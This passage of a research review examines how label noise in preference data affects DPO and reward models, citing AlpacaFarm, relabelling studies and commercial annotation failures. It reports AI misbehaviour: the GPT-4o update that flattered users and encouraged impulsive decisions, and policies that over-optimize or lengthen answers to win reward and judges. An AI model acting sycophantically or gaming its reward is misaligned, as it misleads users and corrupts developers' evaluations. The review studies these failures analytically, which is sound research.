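For plain DPO, the total error is nearly the same whether the flips are random or follow a feature, so comparing total error alone would miss the difference. The error in direction is about 50% larger when the flips follow a feature, and rDPO's correction for the overall flip rate does not reduce it. The simulations used somewhat different data for the two cases, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, since training on the true labels gave almost the same error in direction for both, about 0.15. *Learning Where It Matters* also found that flips tied to answer length did far more harm than random ones, which suggests that language models have the same weakness.

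The claim that errors on close pairs are the most damaging has less support. The evidence comes from reversing all the close pairs, using measures of closeness that may not match the true gap. In the robot study, it also depends largely on a filter built for random flips.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would hold the error rate constant and separate three things that the existing studies mix together: how close the pairs are, whether the annotator guesses or reverses, and whether errors follow some other feature. Researchers would take pairs with a known gold reward, which the learner never sees, and use it to decide which pairs are close. Each of these conditions makes 15% of all labels wrong:

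- random flips on all pairs
- guesses on the closest 30% of pairs
- reversal of every label on the closest 15%
- reversal of every label on the clearest 15%
- flips that always favour the longer answer, spread evenly over close and clear pairs.

They would train the same language model on each set of labels with plain DPO, rDPO and a method that filters suspicious labels, then compare the gold rewards of the outputs. If only the error rate matters, all five conditions should do about equally badly under plain DPO. If the direction of errors matters most, guesses on close pairs should do the least harm, and flips towards longer answers should do more harm than random ones. If Wu's result generalizes, reversing labels on the closest pairs should do more damage than reversing them on the clearest. Differences that appear only with the filter would suggest that the method caused them, rather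 than the labels.

The experiment would not be very large. In Luo and colleagues' tests on a language model, win rates usually varied by one or two points between runs, so about six runs per condition should be enough to detect a difference of four points. Returns on the robot tasks vary much more. With a standard deviation of 100, detecting a difference of 50 would take about 60 runs per condition, compared with the five that Li and colleagues had.

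Researchers could also use the same pairs to find out which condition real annotators resemble. If a program can check the answers to the questions, they could ask 20 people to judge each pair and sort the results by how close the two answers are. Error rates near one half on the close pairs would indicate guessing. Rates well above one half on any recognisable group of pairs would mean that people consistently reverse some labels.

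## Whether controlled experiments predict what happens in real pipelines

Even that experiment would use labels that researchers had deliberately altered. Developers who want to act on such results also need to know whether a method that does well on altered labels also does well on ordinary human ones.

### AlpacaFarm's comparison of simulated and human feedback

The most direct evidence that results carry over comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which ran the same training methods twice, once on labels from crowdworkers and once on labels from a simulator. Crowdworkers then judged the models trained on human labels, and the simulator judged the others.

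The simulator consisted of 13 annotators, each a different prompt for one of three OpenAI models. When it supplied training labels, it reversed 25% of them at random. The table gives percentage win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

| Model | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
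| Expert iteration (training on best-of-N outputs) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Model trained on 52,000 example answers, no comparisons | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Starting model, 10,000 example answers, no comparisons | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Further training on the chosen outputs only | 36.6 | 37.9 |

Across all the systems, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. That figure includes existing models, such as GPT-4, that were used without retraining. Without them the correlation is 0.94, because two adjacent systems swap places. The four methods that learned from comparisons had the same order in both rankings, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

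Effect sizes carried over less well. No trained model beat Davinci003 in simulation, but two did with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues also settled on a penalty of 0.02 for moving away from the starting model with human labels, ten times the 0.002 they used with simulated ones, though the right value depends partly on the scale of the rewards.

None of the methods in the table corrects for label errors, and the researchers trained DPO only in simulation. Their result supports using a simulator to choose between standard training methods, but it doesn't show whether a corrected loss that outperforms plain DPO in simulation would still do so with human labels. More recent studies of such losses, including those by Luo and colleagues and Cho and colleagues, don't repeat the comparison between simulated and human labels. The nearest recent equivalent is in robotics, where *Video-Based Optimal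 Transport* found similar average scores with both kinds of labels. That is encouraging, but it is a weaker test than checking whether the methods rank in the same order.

### How much noise the simulator needed

Over-optimization happens when a policy keeps gaining reward-model score while people like its outputs less. With human labels, win rates in AlpacaFarm rose and then fell as training went on or as N grew in best-of-N sampling. The noisy simulator reproduced this pattern. A single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though it agreed with the majority of crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did (65% compared with 66%). Win rates judged by that prompt kept rising, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result. A simulated annotator can therefore match people's choices well and still lead to wrong conclusions about training.

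Over-optimization in best-of-N was mostly due to random label flips. It occurred with one GPT-4 prompt and flips, but not with thirteen annotators and no flips. Of the flip rates tested (0, 17.5, 25 and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced it.

The researchers chose the 25% flip rate because it produced over-optimization, not because it measured human error, and their figures suggest that people are less noisy than that. One crowdworker's label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 26% for the simulator without flips and 43% with them. If disagreement were spread evenly over the pairs, a flip rate of about 12% would have matched the crowdworkers. At 17.5% the simulator would already have been noisier than people, yet it still showed no over-optimization. Human labels may therefore contain some other flaw that a policy can exploit, and the extra random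 flips may have substituted for it.

The noise also made the labels worse for training. When crowdworkers judged the results, PPO trained on the noisy simulator's labels won 43% of comparisons with Davinci003, no better than the starting model's 44%. PPO trained on the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%.

### Flips on top of existing errors

Many noise experiments start from public human labels and treat them as clean. Suppose that 25% of the labels are already wrong and researchers flip another 30% at random. Some of the flips land on wrong labels and put them right, so the share of wrong labels becomes

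0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40.

By the same calculation, if the original labels have a noise rate of 25%, flipping 10, 20 or 40% of them raises it to 30, 35 or 45%. An experiment that adds 0 to 40% noise therefore tests total noise rates of 25 to 45%.

Errors already present in public datasets both support and weaken the view that ordinary noise does little harm. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on these datasets fell little until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, the total error rate at that point was 40 to 45%, so the reward models tolerated more noise than the flip rate suggests. But the baseline would also have been worse than one trained on clean labels. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, a dataset with 25% random errors carries as much information as a clean one a quarter of its size, and an experiment that only adds flips can't measure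 how much that initial loss of information reduced accuracy.

Corrected losses face a related problem. Researchers usually give rDPO the rate at which they flipped labels, here 0.3, while the actual rate is 0.4. The formula for a wrong guess gives a leftover rate of

(0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 2 × 0.30) = 0.25,

which is exactly the error rate of the original data. When rDPO recovers the result "without noise", it has recovered the result of training on the public dataset, mistakes included. Its gain of a few points on Anthropic's unaltered dialogues is smaller but closer to what developers want to know.

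Flipping labels at random may also add errors to pairs that annotators judge correctly, rather than to the ones they find hard. Suppose annotators guess on half the pairs and get the other half right, so 25% of labels are wrong. Flipping a random 30% of all labels leaves the error rate on the guessed pairs at 50% but raises it from 0 to 30% on the others.

### Noisy tests and borrowed gold rewards

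Held-out labels also contain errors, which shrink the measured differences between models. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 75%, and a drop in true accuracy from 90% to 80% is measured as a drop from 70% to 65%. In *Learning Where It Matters*, plain DPO's accuracy on Anthropic's dialogues fell from 63.3% to 57.0% with 40% added label flips. If the test labels there had the same 25% error rate, true accuracy would have fallen from about 77% to 64%, twice the measured drop.

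Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a model can learn them from the training labels and then score well on test labels that contain the same errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) may show an example. An ordinary reward model did better on the original validation labels than models trained with measures against noise, so a developer with only those labels would have picked the ordinary model. On labels from GPT-4, and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the original labels agreed, the ordinary model's accuracy fluctuated, while the other models were steadier and better overall. The researchers conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to noise. The results on GPT-4's labels could also reflect a difference in preferences between GPT-4 and the annotators, but that explains the results on the agreed pairs less well.

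Researchers can avoid noisy test labels by scoring outputs with a gold reward. But for open-ended text, the gold reward is usually another model trained on human labels, as it was for Gao and colleagues and for Wu. In the earlier example of the length bonus, a gold reward trained on the labels for the close pair would score the worse output 0.5 higher than the better one. If a policy switched to the worse output, its measured score would rise by 0.5 while its true quality fell by 1.

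Models that act as judges can have the same weakness. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs, and simulated annotators did so in 64%. ChatGPT won 61% of simulated comparisons with Davinci003 when told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. It won 89% without the limit, in a later test with slightly different simulated judges. Much of that difference probably comes from length, so a method can appear to resist noise when it has only made answers longer.

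### Relabelling real preference data

A few studies have tried to correct human labels without adding any errors first. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the pairs in a different order each time. For each pair, they averaged the ten gaps in reward between the chosen and the rejected output. About 25% of the averages were negative, so for those pairs the models on average scored the rejected output higher, even after training on the opposite label.

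They then sorted the pairs by this average and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. The lowest two tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and the next two produced models at about 50%. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths turned them into useful training data. This test is partly circular, because the researchers had selected those pairs for contradicting the general pattern of the labels, and the validation labels follow the same pattern.

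The check against GPT-4 is more informative. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, 54% of pairs with an average near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages. With GPT-4 as judge, policies trained with the corrected reward models also gave clearly better answers to harmful prompts and somewhat better answers to ordinary ones.

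Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *RLTHF* with one reward model. They flipped every label that contradicted the reward model's ranking, which was 25% of the labels for the HH-RLHF dialogues and 20% for a set of Reddit summaries, and ran DPO on the original and the flipped data. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, the win rate against the starting model was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the flipped labels on the dialogues, and 59.4% and 60.2% on the summaries. With 4,000 test prompts for each task, the first gain is about four standard errors and the second is less than one.

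Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogues are wrong. Removing the suspect pairs raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, for every loss they tried. Plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

Their estimate of the error rate is less certain than the gain. The researchers note that the method's estimates level off once the true rate passes 20%, so an estimate of 25% could mean a true rate nearer 40%, as it did in the test on film reviews. The method was almost perfect on another test set, a version of the Anthropic dialogues in which GPT-4 had rewritten the poor answers. But after the rewriting, the two answers in many pairs probably differed widely in quality, which makes a flipped label easy to spot. The original dialogues contain many pairs of similar quality, which the method can mistake for errors.

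### Does disagreement show that a label is wrong?

All three studies arrive at about 25% for Anthropic's dialogues, but they aren't independent confirmations, because they all test whether a label is unexpected given a trained model's predictions, and several quite different situations would produce that result. The table assumes that the reward model has fitted the labels well.

| What the labels contain | Labels the model disagrees with | How many of those are mistakes | What flipping them does |
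|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs, 25% random errors | 25% | All | Restores the true labels |
| Honest votes on pairs with a gap of 1.1 | 25% | None | Turns a 75–25 split into a unanimous vote, with no limit on the fitted gap |
| Two groups, 75% and 25%, who want different things | 25% | None | Erases the smaller group |
| A true gap of 1 and a bonus of 1.5 for the worse, longer output | 38% | None, because these labels favour the better output | Makes every label favour the worse output |

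HH-RLHF probably contains some of each. Mistakes seem likely among the most extreme pairs. In one, the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test, and the ten reward models scored the rejected answer 5.86 higher. GPT-4's low agreement with such labels also suggests mistakes, though a shared bias toward long answers would also make GPT-4 and the reward models disagree with this label.

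Flipping labels is harder to justify towards the middle of the range. In another published example, where the average gap is 0.003, both outputs answer a request for a running routine by asking what kind the user wants, so neither label would be a mistake.

The third row of the table may matter as well. When Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the pairs that their method had removed, they found many in which the model should have refused the prompt but both outputs gave information. They attribute the inconsistent labels to this. But the labels could also be inconsistent because the dataset mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In that case, deleting the pairs removes a conflict that developers might prefer to settle openly.

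Higher win rates are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Turning split votes into unanimous ones widens the fitted reward gaps, so at the same β the policy moves further from its starting point. Some of the gain may come from this larger shift, which could be tested by comparing against plain DPO with a smaller β. The judges were also language models, which may share the reward models' preferences.

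To test whether flagged labels are mistakes, new annotators can judge a mix of flagged and unflagged pairs without knowing which is which. With 400 flagged pairs, the share of flagged labels they reject would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Several judgments per pair would help distinguish mistakes from pairs on which annotators disagree. The new annotators would also need better conditions than the first group, or they might repeat the same errors.

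### People who are right by construction

In the RLTHF pipeline, a language model labels everything, a reward model finds the labels that look doubtful, and people check only those. When people checked 6% of the dialogues, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%.

Xu and colleagues did not recruit new annotators, however. They treated the flipped dataset as the truth and drew their "human" answers from it. They explain that mistakes in the original labels are hard to separate from the difficult pairs that the method sends to people, which would penalise the method unfairly. In a working pipeline the penalty would be real, because annotators would spend their time on the pairs where they are probably least reliable, whereas the simulated person in the experiment was always right. The 89.6% figure is also not an estimate of agreement with the original annotators, since a model that matched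 the revised training labels perfectly would match only 75% of the original ones.

Most controlled experiments also train on a fixed set of pairs, while many developers collect new ones as the policy improves. This can change the error rate. If the policy's outputs become more alike, votes on them split more evenly. About 27% of honest votes favour the worse output at a gap of 1, and 38% do at a gap of 0.5. Annotators may also make more mistakes once training has made wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found. A flip rate measured at the start would then be out of date. If the true rate rose to 35% while the correction stayed at 20%, the leftover rate would be 25%.

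The reward model also deteriorates during reinforcement learning. In *Secrets of RLHF*, it distinguished less and less between outputs for the same prompt as the policy changed. The paper counters this by training the reward model to spread its scores on the new outputs while still fitting the old labels, and reports steady improvement over three to four rounds. This avoids the cost of new labels, but without them no one checks whether the wider score gaps favor the better outputs.

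### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented failure in a commercial pipeline is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company released the update to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, and by the weekend could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

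OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates. Reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

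A small example shows why weights matter so much. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting a user's false belief 0.20 higher than agreeing with it, while user feedback scores agreeing 0.30 higher than correcting. The model initially agrees 20% of the time, and β is 0.05.

| Weight on user feedback | Combined gap in favour of agreeing | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 0.5% |
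| 30% | −0.05 | 8% |
| 40% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | +0.05 | 40% |

The bias in the user feedback is the same in every row. When the feedback has a low weight, the bias only slows the model's improvement, but a modest further increase in the weight makes the model worse than it was at the start. These numbers are invented because OpenAI doesn't give the real ones.

OpenAI's A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new model, relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to please users would do well on these measures, so the tests missed the problem. Noisy validation labels can fail in the same way. The offline tests also looked good, but none of those that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it. A few careful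 judges had noticed something that a larger body of user feedback concealed. However, it isn't known how often such doubts prove unfounded, so the episode doesn't establish that testers' judgement should usually override user feedback.

OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The rollback couldn't isolate the cause, because the update had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and restoring the old version reversed all of these changes at once. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI still considers user feedback useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

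The feedback also differs from the labels in most experiments. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate one answer without seeing an alternative, and they choose when to rate. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. If that is right, many of the ratings may have accurately recorded how users felt at the time, and the mistake was to treat them as a measure of what served those users later.

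### Quality problems in commercial annotation

Futurism, citing documents that the magazine Inc. obtained, reported that contributors flooded a Scale AI programme with what the documents call spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme was supposed to supply subject experts to train Google's AI systems. The spam included gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from GPT models, and many of the contributors who submitted it still got paid.

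Copying from AI systems remains a problem. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for doing this. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit their work for such shortcuts.

Copied preference labels may be harder to deal with than random ones. A worker who clicks at random disagrees with colleagues, so an agreement check will find them. Workers who all consult the same chatbot agree with one another, so their shared mistakes look like consensus. For example, AlpacaFarm kept 16 of 34 applicants based on a 25-question test, and later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Someone who had pasted in GPT-4's choices would have passed that second check.

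Screening can also remove good workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes Scale AI spreadsheets, found by Business Insider, that sorted workers into groups such as "high quality" and "cheating" and marked some as mistakenly banned. A company that judges workers by their agreement with the majority may also lose those who hold a minority view or notice an error that others miss.

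Working conditions probably contribute. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists problems including unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes the experience of Katya, a worker at the data company Mercor. Managers never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and they cancelled it within days. Her next offer came with 45 minutes' notice of a Sunday evening induction, after which she rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep.

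Katya's first project reflects a wider change in annotation work. She and several hundred others wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria for judging answers. According to the article, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for such criteria, because models trained on simple ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable. Criteria may reduce careless errors, but a badly written one creates a systematic bias because it affects every answer graded with it, whereas a slip in one comparison affects only one label.

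These accounts cover particular projects, some come from people with a grievance, and none includes an error rate. They show that serious failures occur in commercial annotation, including work for the largest developers, but not how common those failures are or how many bad labels reach training after review.

### What companies don't publish

Developers know much more about their own labels than outsiders do. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is unusually open, yet it omits the weights of the reward signals and the amount of user feedback. The agreement rates that researchers still cite, for Anthropic's dialogues and InstructGPT, date from 2022. For current models, companies generally don't publish

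- what share of the labels comes from paid annotators, users and other models
- how often two annotators agree, or one annotator agrees with their own earlier choice
- how many labels screening removes, and by what rule
- how often developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model
- how much weight each reward signal gets.

Without agreement rates, outsiders cannot judge whether a commercial dataset lies on the gentle or the steep part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. A company could measure its agreement rate at little cost. If a second annotator judged 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the company could publish the rate without releasing any data.
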